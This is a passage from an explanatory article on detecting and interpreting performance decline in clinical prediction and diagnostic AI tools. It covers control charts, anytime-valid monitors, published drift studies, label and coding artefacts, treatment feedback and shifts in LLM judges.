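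These were tests run with hindsight, and Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, show how much hindsight can distort. St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in September 2000, amid newspaper reports that eight of the last ten patients had died. The researchers applied seven tests to all 371 transplants since 1986, using a death rate of 15% as the benchmark. Overall, 21% of patients had died within 30 days. By that measure five of the last ten had died, and the newspapers had presumably counted over a different period. Six of the tests looked for a high death rate and found one at some point:

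| Test | Operation at first alarm | Still positive at the end | Chance of a false alarm over the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average death rate differs from 15% | 16 | Yes | 17% |
| Average death rate above 20% | 19 | No | 28% |
| Eight deaths in any ten operations | 230 | No | 0.2% |
| Five deaths in a row | 230 | No | 2.3% |
| Sequential probability ratio test | 56 | Yes | 5% |
| CUSUM | 57 | Yes | 11% |

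The seventh test, a chart of expected minus observed deaths, detected only an improvement early in the programme. Someone who wanted to defend or condemn the unit could have found a test that supported their view. Poloniecki and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate when the decision to test and the choice of test come after the bad results.

They report that their CUSUM would run for an average of 3,662 operations before signalling at a death rate of 15%, but their figure of 29 operations at a death rate of 20% needs correcting. The chart they describe signals at 9.4 and gains an average of just 0.025 per operation at the higher rate, so it would need hundreds of operations to signal.

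Whether March counts towards the cardiology team's CUSUM total depends on when the decision to use the chart was made. If a CUSUM was already running in all four specialties, March counts. If the team sets one up because March looked bad, the chart should start from zero in April, and three more months with 16 errors each would trigger the alarm in June.

### Simpler charts and change points

Run rules flag patterns that chance seldom produces, such as several months in a row on the same side of the average. For example, the team might act after two consecutive months at 84% or lower. A stable tool would set off that rule about once in 650 months. A tool at 84% would set it off after about five months on average, which is little better than the single-month limit, but anyone can apply the rule without a calculation.

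An exponentially weighted moving average blends each new figure with the previous average. If the new month gets a weight of 20% and every month from March comes in at 84%, the average falls from 90% to 88.8% in March, 87.8% in April and 87.1% in May. With 100 cases a month, the usual lower limit for this average is 87%, so the alarm would come in June, one month after the CUSUM's. Many clinicians will find a smoothed percentage easier to read than a sum of logarithms. Feng and colleagues note that both charts assume the team knows the normal average and its usual variation before the change.

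Surgeons have long used an even simpler chart, which plots the running difference between expected and observed deaths. In simulations by Woodall and Steiner, reported in *Debate*, the risk-adjusted CUSUM was much better than this chart at detecting change.

After an alarm, the team will want to know when the decline began so that it can look for what changed then. The decline began roughly when the CUSUM last rose from zero. In the steady decline, the CUSUM was last at zero in February, which suggests that something changed in March. Likelihood-ratio methods instead try every possible starting month and keep the one that best fits the data. They can also estimate the size of the change, so the team does not have to assume 15% in advance.

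Bayesian change-point detection estimates the probability that a change began at each possible time, and updates these probabilities as cases arrive. Dolin and colleagues value its explicit treatment of uncertainty, but object that it depends on well-chosen prior probabilities, which hospitals rarely have. It also doesn't show which patients or inputs the change affected.

### Monitors that allow constant checking

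A hospital that gets its labels quickly may want to test its model every day. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that a team applying an ordinary 5% test daily will almost certainly have a false alarm within a year. An anytime-valid test avoids this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often or long the team looks. The CUSUM limits only how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

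The simplest anytime-valid test for the cardiology audit would multiply the likelihood ratios from the day the tool went live, without a floor, and signal when the product reached 20. By Ville's inequality, a tool with an error rate of 10% would have at most a 5% chance of ever triggering a signal. But the twelve good months before March would have pushed the sum of the logarithms down to −13.1, and the test would signal only when that sum reached +3.0. At 16 errors a month, the sum would take ten months to rise that far.

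PITMonitor, Farran's method, avoids the problem by betting on every possible starting time at once. It tracks calibration by working out where each case's actual outcome fell within the range the model predicted, then ranking that position among all the earlier ones. While nothing changes, every rank is equally likely. If some ranks start to appear more often, the monitor shifts its bets towards them and its winnings grow. Later starting times get a smaller share of the initial stake, so they need more evidence. If the cardiology team spread its stake the same way across the months of the audit, the alarm would come after five months with 16 errors each, compared with three for the CUSUM. In return for the extra two months, the team would have a 95% chance of never having a false alarm.

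Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change and 189 for a gradual one. When the change began in one part of the data and spread in stages, the delay was 1,919 cases, which would be 19 months of cardiology audits. An older detector, ADWIN, was faster in all three settings and had fewer false alarms, though it has no false-alarm guarantee for longer streams. Four other detectors, run with default settings, raised false alarms in more than 90% of the streams.

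Farran acknowledges that PITMonitor reacts to accumulated evidence, so it may respond late or not at all to a brief deviation. That may suit a team trying to learn whether March's dip will last, but a two-week scanner fault can harm patients without triggering an alarm. Farran suggests running a faster detector alongside it, though this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. PITMonitor also signals when calibration improves, and it can be slow to detect a change that follows a long stable period.

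### Why one hospital's threshold may not suit another

*KAISEN*, the study with 48 simulated monitoring runs, shows what can happen when a team applies a threshold from one population to another. Its CUSUM tracked the gap in error rates between patients on Medicaid or without insurance and patients with commercial insurance. Each monitoring window had 1,200 patients, and the researchers introduced a lasting change at window 20. They set the alarm threshold at a multiple of the ordinary variation measured in the first eight windows.

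With the threshold at the middle setting, six standard deviations, the chart detected 40 of the 48 changes. The average delay for those 40 was 2.5 windows, or about 3,000 patients. The chart also raised 27 false alarms, an average of one every 21 windows. Increasing the threshold from four standard deviations to eight cut the false alarms from 59 to 11 but nearly doubled the average delay, from 1.46 windows to 2.87.

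The errors were spread very unevenly, which the averages don't show. The researchers had generated three versions of the patient population for each of 16 diseases. All 27 false alarms came from five runs of one version, while seven of the eight missed changes came from another. This second version had the noisiest baseline, so the automatic rule set its highest threshold where the change was hardest to see. Seven changes went undetected at all three settings.

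For this reason, the researchers recommend no default threshold. They advise a hospital to decide in advance how often it can accept a false alarm, set the threshold using stable data from its own patients, and repeat the process when its patient population changes. The data were synthetic and covered only three versions of the population, so the study can't show how often a threshold set elsewhere would fail in practice. It does show that a monitor can have an acceptable average performance and still work badly in most places where it is used.

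A noisy baseline is less of a problem for the cardiology chart, because the team can calculate the sampling variation in a percentage from the number of cases. But the chart still depends on the assumed error rate of 10%. If the tool's error rate in some specialty had been 12% all along, the same chart would raise an alarm roughly every 20 months with no new decline. If the error rate had been 7%, it could rise to 12% and the chart would barely change. Steiner and colleagues ran a second CUSUM to detect improvement alongside the one for decline. When the second chart signals, the team knows that its assumed error rate is too high and can reset both charts before a real decline is missed.

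## How often clinical models decline, and how fast

March's 16 errors are about five times as likely if the tool's error rate has risen to 15% as if it is still 10%. How worried the cardiology team should be depends on how often tools like theirs go into lasting decline. If that happens to a tool once in fifty years, March was almost certainly bad luck, but if it happens every other year, decline is a serious possibility.

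Nobody seems to have followed a representative sample of clinical models over time. A few researchers have followed tools in daily use, but it is more common to build a model from old records and test it on records from later years, which shows how a model's performance changes if nobody maintains it.

### Sudden falls in tools already in use

In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) checked the stored predictions of two models running in the record system of Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One, VSAIL, estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. Its team tracks the number needed to screen, the number of patients the model flags for each one who has the outcome. In the first year of use, from December 2019, the monthly median was 19. It jumped in February 2021, and the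 median from then on was 136.

The hospital had started to apply the unchanged model to a much broader group of patients, in whom the outcome was rarer. The median was still 22 among the kind of patients the model had been used for from the start. A team with only the overall figure would have seen performance become seven times worse in a month and stay that way.

Vanderbilt's other model, LACE+, estimates at discharge the risk that a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. For each month from January 2018 to March 2022, Davis, Walsh and Matheny compared the number of readmissions with the number the model predicted. The observed-to-expected ratio went up and down for two and a half years without a significant trend. In the last year it may have started to fall, which could mean that the model had begun to overstate the risk or that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions.

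The US Veterans Health Administration runs a far larger tool, the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which ranks more than 5 million veterans by their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a version introduced in January 2019. They recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and looked at the tenth of veterans with the highest scores. No measure changed significantly between 2016 and 2018, but the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020. Accuracy was 89.9% in both 2016 and 2020, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed this drop.

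Kolla and colleagues link the decline mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, but their yearly figures fit that explanation poorly. The positive predictive value was 18.4% for the December 2018 scores, 15.7% for December 2019 and 14.3% for December 2020. About two-thirds of the fall therefore came between the 2018 and 2019 scores. The 90-day outcomes for the 2019 scores were complete in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached US hospitals. The study's pre-pandemic comparison ended with the 2018 scores and its pandemic comparison began with the 2019 scores, so neither included the drop from 2018 to 2019, which was the largest.

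In that same year, the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.9% to 3.1%, and by the end of the study it was 3.0%. Even if the score's sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their 2016 levels, this lower rate would have cut the positive predictive value to about 15%. So most of the decline in positive predictive value came from the drop in hospitalizations and deaths. The AUC was stable, but the predicted risks had become inaccurate for the veterans at highest risk. The data end in early 2021, and Kolla and colleagues leave open whether performance recovered.

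The pandemic is a more likely cause of the decline reported in *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), by Ravi Parikh and colleagues. The algorithm estimates a patient's risk of dying within 180 days, so that clinicians can discuss end-of-life care in time. A cancer centre in Pennsylvania had used it since January 2019. In an early analysis of 237,336 visits, the algorithm missed 41% of the patients who went on to die when it was used before the pandemic, and 57.5% when it was used between June and December 2020. Patients were having fewer blood tests during the pandemic, and the algorithm tended to give low risks to people with no recent results. Parikh and colleagues call the decline "substantial and sustained", although neither calibration nor the overall ranking of patients worsened markedly. The early analysis found no recovery by the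 end of 2020.

### Slow declines over several years

The longest record of gradual decline is for EuroSCORE, a formula that surgeons use to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. EuroSCORE had gone from overstating the risk by about a third to predicting nearly three times the actual rate. This very large error took ten years to build up, with the ratio of predicted to actual mortality growing by only about half a percent a month.

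Sharon Davis, the lead author of the Vanderbilt study, had earlier found the same kind of drift in newer types of model. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven regression and machine-learning methods for predicting hospital-acquired kidney injury, using national records from Veterans Affairs hospitals. Davis and her colleagues trained the models on admissions in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed at around 0.75, but every model increasingly overstated the risk. The incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over those years, so a model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have overstated the risk by about a quarter by the end. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions.

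Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, report a similar result for deaths within 30 days of admission. They built the models on 2006 admissions and tested them on admissions from the next seven years. All the models kept ranking patients as well as before, but all except the neural network lost calibration.

These findings apply only loosely to the cardiology tool, because the hospital judges it on accuracy. A tool that suggests whichever diagnosis it scores highest can overstate every probability and still pick the right diagnosis. Overstated risks are more likely to reduce accuracy when a tool flags patients above a fixed risk, because they push more healthy people over the threshold.

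Ranking also declined in a UK study of heart surgery. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on 69,891 operations between January 2017 and March 2019. On the fitted trend lines, the AUC of the best model, an XGBoost model, fell from 0.843 to about 0.825 over those 27 months, and the neural network's fell from 0.831 to about 0.79. A composite of five measures fell for every model.

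To judge whether the decline mattered to patients, Dong and colleagues used net benefit, a measure that rewards correct decisions and penalizes wrong ones. They extended each trend line to January 2030, when the neural network's net benefit would have dropped from 0.9035 to 0.8808 and XGBoost's from 0.9051 to 0.8962. They call only the neural network's drop clinically significant. But they had observed only 27 months, during which the neural network lost about 0.004 and XGBoost about 0.0015. The rest of the projected loss assumes that both trends stay linear for almost eleven more years. In *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models"* (2024), one reviewer asks for clarification of the drift's clinical significance and objects that the composite score is hard to interpret.

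The UK models may not have declined. Dong and colleagues report P values below 0.0001, but they resampled their data 1,000 times and ran some of the tests as though each resample were a new observation, which makes almost any difference look significant. The standard deviation of XGBoost's composite score across resamples was 0.005, which is a fair estimate of its standard error over the whole test period. A quarter contains about a ninth of the operations, so the standard error is roughly three times as large for one quarter, and about 0.021 for the difference between two quarters. The reported fall from the first quarter of 2017 to the first quarter of 2019 was 0.029, which chance alone could easily produce. All the models fell together, but this adds little evidence of a real decline because they were all making predictions for the same patients.

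Some models hold up well. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium in several hospitals. Their AUCs did not change significantly over the years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but this did not make the models less useful for clinical decisions. In *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, a lung cancer research model that no clinic was using kept its calibration on later patients without adjustment.

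The cardiology team's tool scored 92% in February and 84% in March. None of the gradual declines above was nearly that fast, so ageing of this kind would explain at most a small fraction of the drop. The remaining explanations are chance, a temporary problem, a fault in the audit or an abrupt change.

### Seasonal swings and temporary falls

A hospital's patients differ between winter and summer, so a model's performance could plausibly vary with the seasons, but the evidence for this is thin. Dong and colleagues mention seasonal fluctuations in their composite score, but their test period contains most calendar months only twice, and the monthly scores are so noisy that it would take many more years of data to distinguish a winter dip from chance. The CAN study scored veterans only in December, so its results can't show seasonal changes. The cardiology team has only one earlier March for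 comparison, which is also too little to establish a seasonal pattern.

Temporary falls in performance are probably more common than the literature suggests, because few people write a paper about a bad month that passed. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* gives a partial example from a hospital where, in the first wave, surgeons did fewer planned operations and the patients were sicker. After the second wave, the mix of cases had almost returned to what it was before the pandemic, but anaesthetists still recorded a standard grade of patients' fitness more carefully than before. The example is only partial because these are changes in the data going into the model, and a model's accuracy may not recover at the same pace.

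Other models recovered only because someone updated them. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) studied 34,912 patients in hospital with COVID-19 at Northwell Health in New York between March 2020 and May 2022. They built a model that predicts whether a patient will survive 28 days. As treatment, vaccination and the virus changed, 28-day survival rose from 77% among earlier patients to 89% among later ones. Without updates, the model's AUC barely fell, from 0.772 to 0.758, but the typical gap between predicted and actual survival grew from 4.7 percentage points to 11.9. When Levy and colleagues recalibrated the model each time the gap passed 3 points, the overall gap shrank to 1.6. Just moving all the predictions up or down together reduced it to 2.1, so nearly all the error came from the general improvement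 in survival.

### A rough base rate

Five of these tools ran in a hospital's own systems while researchers tracked them. That count includes the Amsterdam blood-culture model, whose predictions clinicians never saw.

| Tool | Years followed in operation | Lasting fall in the measure tracked? |
|---|---|---|
| LACE+ | 4.3 | No clear fall |
| VSAIL | 2.2 | Yes, when the hospital widened its use |
| CAN score | 2.2 | Yes, mostly because the outcome became rarer |
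| Cancer mortality algorithm | 2.0 | Yes, during the pandemic |
| Amsterdam blood-culture model | 1.0 | No |

That makes three lasting falls in just under twelve combined years of operation, or about one per tool every four years. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from one fall in 19 years to one every 16 months, even if these five tools were a fair sample.

These cases are not a fair sample, because researchers are more likely to examine a model, and journals to publish the result, when something has changed, and these years include a pandemic. Excluding the cancer algorithm's decline during the pandemic and VSAIL's decline when it was used more widely, only one decline remains. Some apparent declines also start from a benchmark that was too high. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) found across several datasets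 that ordinary testing, which ignores when patients were treated, overestimates how well a model will perform in use.

Other biases make decline look rarer than it is. The published tools belong to large institutions with data scientists who maintain them, while a small hospital may never discover that its model has failed. Davis, Walsh and Matheny mention that local drift has already forced hospitals to switch off proprietary tools, and most such cases are probably never published. The biases towards finding decline seem stronger, so the estimate of one fall every four years is more likely to be too high than too low for a tool in ordinary times, but the size of the error is unknown.

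Even a rough rate helps interpret March's result. One fall every four years means about a 2% chance of a fall in any month. If March's result is about five times as likely after a decline as without one, the probability that a decline has just begun rises from 2% to about 11%. The lowest and highest rates above would give 2% and 27%. The calculation considers only two explanations, chance and a fall to 85% accuracy that began in March. It leaves out temporary problems and faulty labels. On this evidence, chance is still the more likely explanation, but an 11% risk of a lasting decline is too high to ignore.

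People often quote the figure that 91% of AI models degrade over time, and the team would get a very different answer if it started from that. The figure comes from a 2022 paper by Daniel Vela and colleagues, who trained four standard types of model on datasets from several industries, including finance, transport and weather. Of the 128 pairings of a model with a dataset, 91% got worse over time. Each dataset counts four times in that total, and the health-care data concerned hospital operations, not diagnosis. The researchers built the models for the experiment, so the result describes models that nobody maintains. The percentage also doesn't show how far or how fast each model declined.

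If the cardiology team started with a 91% probability that its tool had declined, the March results would raise it to 98%. An ordinary month with ten errors would instead lower it only to 77%, so the team would still believe the tool was probably failing even though it had just met its benchmark.

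## When the measurement changes and the model does not

The 11% estimate assumes that the tool really made 16 errors in March and that the audit measured it the same way as before, but neither is certain. Apparent degradation is a fall in the measured figure while the tool remains as useful as it was. Hidden degradation occurs when the tool gets worse but the figure stays level or rises. The same measurement faults can cause both, so a team that checks its data only after a bad month will miss hidden degradation.

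### Late labels

Suppose the hospital confirms 60% of its cardiology diagnoses within two weeks, mostly for emergency patients, who have all their tests at once. The tool is right in 85% of these cases, which are harder to diagnose. The other 40% are for outpatients who wait up to three months for a scan, and the tool is right in 97.5% of those. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 97.5%, or 90%.

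If the team usually waited three months before drawing its audit sample but drew March's in mid-April, nearly all 100 cases would come from the quickly confirmed group. An unchanged tool would then make about 15 errors, close to March's 16. If the quickly confirmed cases were instead the easy ones, the early sample would make the tool look better than it is and could hide a real decline.

Readmission models have a related problem because their labels take 30 days to complete. If a dashboard counts patients who have not yet been readmitted as "not readmitted", correct recent warnings look like false alarms.

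Feng and colleagues suggest using an earlier outcome as a stand-in for the one the model predicts. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, a team could track how well it predicts survival at five days. They argue that such a stand-in need not meet the standards of drug trials, because a false alarm does less harm here. But it would miss a decline that affected only predictions of later deaths.

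### Selective labels

Sometimes only the patients the model flagged get the test that confirms the diagnosis. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. They had described it in ordinary diagnostic tests by 1983, according to *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023).

In the earlier example of 1,000 screened patients, the model flagged 170, of whom 80 were ill, and missed another 20 who were ill. Its accuracy was 89%. If the hospital stops testing unflagged patients, the audit will contain only the 170 flagged ones, and measured accuracy will drop to 47%. Measured sensitivity will rise to 100%, because the 20 missed patients are no longer in the data.

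Now suppose the model itself gets worse and flags only 60 of the 100 ill patients, along with 68 healthy ones. The share of flags that are correct is still 47%. The number of missed patients has doubled to 40, but measured sensitivity is still 100% because the audit contains none of them.

The hospital can correct for this by testing a random tenth of the unflagged patients and counting each of them ten times. The estimate is right on average but imprecise, since about one such sample in eight would contain none of the 20 missed patients.

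The tool can also influence the label, because doctors see its suggestion before deciding. Suppose the tool is wrong in 16 of 100 cases, and doctors record its wrong answer as the final diagnosis in six of them. The audit will show 90% accuracy. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. Reviewers should therefore confirm diagnoses without seeing the tool's answer. But if the hospital introduced that rule in March, measured accuracy could fall from 90% to 84% just because the audit had started to count errors it used to miss.

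### Changed definitions

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists changes in how hospitals measure and record data among the reasons a model's past results stop applying. Suppose six of the 100 cardiology patients each month have mild damage to the heart muscle. The tool suggests a heart attack for all six, and through February the hospital's coders recorded the same diagnosis. In March, the coders start recording "myocardial injury" instead, under a new coding guide. The tool still gives the same suggestions for the same kinds of patients, but the audit counts six more errors and accuracy falls from 90% to 84%.

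If the new code affects only billing, the tool's performance has not really declined. But if patients with the new diagnosis need different treatment, the tool's suggestion is now wrong in a way that matters to them.

### Changed case mix

As the risk-adjusted chart showed, an audit with more difficult cases than usual can produce 16 errors from an unchanged tool. An easier mix can hide a real decline:

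| | Usual cases | Error rate | Errors | Later cases | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 6% | 4.8 | 95 | 9% | 8.55 |
| Difficult | 20 | 26% | 5.2 | 5 | 29% | 1.45 |
| Total | 100 | 10% | 10 | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The tool's accuracy has fallen by 3 percentage points on both types of patient, but overall accuracy is still 90%. The team can adjust for the change in patient mix by applying the later error rates to the usual mix, which gives 13 errors and an accuracy of 87%. The adjusted figure is noisier, with a standard error of 4.7 points instead of 3, because it relies on only five difficult cases.

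The mix of patients can also change because clinicians use the tool differently. Feng and colleagues mention that clinicians may consult a model only for difficult cases, or too early in a patient's stay. If cardiologists stopped opening the tool for routine patients, its overall accuracy would fall even though its advice on each type of patient was just as good.

### When a correct warning prevents the event

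Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that a model can look worse because it works. A warning leads staff to treat the patient, the treatment prevents the event, and the audit counts the correct warning as a false alarm. For example, if an alert predicts that a patient's blood pressure will drop, a nurse gives fluids, and the pressure stays up, nobody can tell whether the fluids prevented a drop or the alert was wrong.

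Suppose the 1,000 patients are at risk of an event that treatment can prevent. Without treatment, 100 of them would have it, including 80 of the 170 flagged patients. If staff treat everyone flagged and prevent half of those 80 events, 40 flagged patients still have one. Positive predictive value falls from 47% to 24%, sensitivity from 80% to 67% and accuracy from 89% to 85%. Yet the total number of patients who have the event also falls, from 100 to 60.

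This can happen only if the alerts change what staff do. If doctors ignore them, or would have treated the same patients anyway, outcomes stay the same. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) cites research on TREWS, a sepsis warning system that reduced hospital deaths by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. Clinicians' use of TREWS depended on their previous experience with it, so the effect on measured performance may vary over time.

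For treatment feedback to occur, the treatment must also prevent the outcome the model predicts, which is often impossible when that outcome is a diagnosis. If the cardiology tool correctly suggests a heart attack, prompt treatment may save the patient, but the confirmed diagnosis is still a heart attack. Treatment feedback is therefore unlikely to explain what happened in March, though it could seriously distort the figures for a sepsis or readmission score in the same hospital.

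Whether the warning was a false alarm depends on what the model was meant to predict. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) argues that developers must define how a predicted risk accounts for treatment that starts later. If the predicted 47% is the risk without treatment, an event rate of 24% among treated patients doesn't contradict it. If it is the risk under current care, the model now overstates that risk.

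Lenert and colleagues add that the more effective the model and the treatment are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. More effective treatment produces a bigger drop, but if staff respond to warnings the same way every month, the drop happens once, soon after launch. Performance would keep falling only if staff acted on more and more warnings or the treatment kept improving. A fall that starts years after launch, with no change in how staff respond or treat patients, needs another explanation.

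Feedback can also make a bad model look good. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns of self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a model wrongly predicts death for 10 of 100 patients and is right about the other 90. If doctors withdraw life support from four of the ten because of the prediction, and those patients die, measured accuracy rises to 94%.

### Measuring a model that changes treatment

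According to Feng and colleagues, the best statistical solution is to hide the model's predictions for a random group of patients. Those patients' outcomes show how well the model performs when nobody acts on its predictions. But the hospital would be withholding warnings that might save lives, so it would need to resolve the ethical questions first.

Without randomization, the team can use the flagged patients whom staff happened not to treat. If staff treat 153 of the 170 and leave 17 untreated, the team can give each untreated patient a weight of ten. If eight of the 17 have the event, the estimate is 80 of 170, which is correct. This works only if the untreated patients resemble the treated ones after the team adjusts for the recorded information, and if there are enough untreated patients. There are fewer of them when clinicians trust the model more. In simulations by Feng, Gossmann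 and colleagues, a monitor that used such weights never detected the decline when trust was high, even though the researchers gave it the correct weights.

Their own method avoids weights by checking calibration among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. If that risk is 40%, doctors may treat the sickest patients based on unrecorded signs, leaving an observed rate of only 30% among the untreated. The method can still detect a later rise to 38%, as long as this 10-point gap stays constant. If doctors start choosing patients differently, the team could mistake that for a change in the model's performance. High trust generally delayed detection with this method too.

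The researchers also applied it to a model of nausea and vomiting after surgery, using 2,434 patients' records. The method raised an alarm in late 2020, but they suggested several possible causes, including a change in how the hospital gave anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this kind of feedback, describes a method called CB-PDD that is meant to distinguish changes caused by the model from those caused by outside factors.

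Retraining the model on recent data can make matters worse. In the example, a retrained model would give the flagged patients an average risk of 24% instead of 47%. If the hospital treats only patients with a risk above 30%, many of them would lose the treatment that had been protecting them. HealthDay, a medical news service, reports a simulation in which a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, with sensitivity fixed at 90%. Lenert and colleagues recommend including treatments in the model, which requires reliable records of which patients received which treatments.

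### When another model does the scoring

Clinicians can't read every note that a language model drafts, so some teams use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the notes against written criteria. If the judge's developer updates it, the scores can change even if the notes have not. Suppose a judge passes 90 of 100 notes a month. After an update, it also fails six notes that the old version would have passed, and the pass rate drops to 84%.

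Small changes to a judge can have large effects. In an audit of three commercial note-drafting tools, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared two successive versions of a judge on the same proposals. The new version gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the selection made from the top 30% changed.

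A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate, either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no reliable gain between successive releases of the MiniMax family of judges. The latest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one dataset when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends locking the judge's version and repeating the full validation before accepting an update.

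Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already graded. A change in the drafting tool can't affect these old items, so if their scores shift, the judge has changed. If the judge's pass rate on 200 such notes fell from 90% to 84% after the update, the change in the judge would explain the whole drop.

In Li's tests on non-clinical text, this method correctly identified a new judge version in all 60 runs and a stricter scoring prompt in 110 of 120. The usual alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new item, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. But if the tool and the judge both change at about the same time, Li's rule wrongly attributes the whole change to the judge.

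Old notes can't show whether the judge still works on current patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of new notes, including ones the judge passed, without seeing its verdicts. Suppose they review 100 notes a month:

| | Notes the clinicians fail | Notes the judge fails | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10 | |
| After, case A | 10 | 16 | The judge has become stricter |
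| After, case B | 16 | 10 | The notes are worse and the judge is missing it |

Case B is a serious risk because judges are poor at noticing omissions. Across eight judge designs, they did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. A tool could start leaving out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and its score might not change.

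Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using a CUSUM to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge. An alarm could mean that the judge, the tool or the mix of patients had changed, so the team would have to examine all three. Clinicians also disagree with one another. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. Several clinicians should therefore grade the same notes, so that the team knows how much their grades usually differ.

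Judges don't always drift. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge used outside medicine that stayed within the range of human graders in every weekly sample of about 300 texts during a trial. The weekly reviews still revealed types of error that were not visible in the agreement figures.

### Checks to make before calling March a decline

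The cardiology team can make most of these checks before April's figure arrives:

1. Confirm that the audit matched each suggestion to the right patient and that the tool's software version did not change.
2. Recalculate February's accuracy using only the diagnoses that the hospital had confirmed by the same point in the following month.
3. Compare the share of patients with a confirmed diagnosis in March and in earlier months, and check whether the rules for testing them changed.
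4. Apply March's coding rules to February's cases. If the new code for mild heart damage is the cause, February's 92% will fall to about 86%.
5. Recalculate March's accuracy for the usual mix of routine and difficult cases.
6. Ask two cardiologists to diagnose the 16 error cases again, along with a random sample of the other 84, without seeing the tool's suggestions or the original labels. Rechecking only the 16 could raise the accuracy but never lower it.

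For a risk score, the team should also check whether staff now treat more of the flagged patients than they used to.

The other three specialties stayed at 90%, so a fault in the shared audit software is less likely than one in cardiology's own coding, testing or reviewing. The team should run the same checks on a few good months, because correcting only the bad ones would make the tool look better than it is.

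If the cardiologists find that four of the 16 suggestions were right, and the sample of the other 84 reveals no new errors, March has 12 errors and a CUSUM that was already running would stay at zero. If the checks change nothing, all 16 errors count and that CUSUM would rise to 1.69.

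## How the cause shows whether a decline will last

Suppose the cardiology team finishes its checks and confirms all 16 errors. Even if the tool goes on making 16 errors a month, the CUSUM won't raise an alarm until May. The team may be able to tell within days whether the decline will last if it can find out why the tool went wrong. Accuracy should recover if the cause was a borrowed ultrasound machine that the hospital has since returned, but it will stay low if a technician changed a setting and nobody has changed it back.

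### From a cause to a forecast

The argument for looking at causes has four steps:

1. A real fall in accuracy lasts about as long as its cause. The figures for Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model stayed poor because the hospital went on applying the model to a broader group of patients.
2. Many causes have a predictable duration. New scanner software stays until someone replaces it, while an influenza outbreak ends by itself.
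3. Evidence about the cause is available sooner than more months of accuracy figures. The team can read software logs, laboratory notices and the records of the 16 error cases straight away.
4. A team that establishes the cause after one bad month can therefore predict whether the fall will last.

The first step has exceptions. A vendor may repair a fault without announcing it, and a temporary event can cause lasting changes, as the pandemic did in how anaesthetists recorded patients' fitness.

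A more serious objection is that people find causes too easily, because something is always changing in a hospital. Suppose ten kinds of event could plausibly harm the tool, and each happens about once a year. At least one would occur in 58% of months, so a team that accepted any of them as a cause could find something to blame for more than half of its chance dips.

To avoid blaming a chance dip on an unrelated event, the team can write down in advance which events count and which cases each should affect. With three events on the list, a month has a 23% chance of containing at least one. If the team also requires errors to cluster in the affected cases to a degree that would occur by chance only 5% of the time, about 1% of chance dips will pass both tests.

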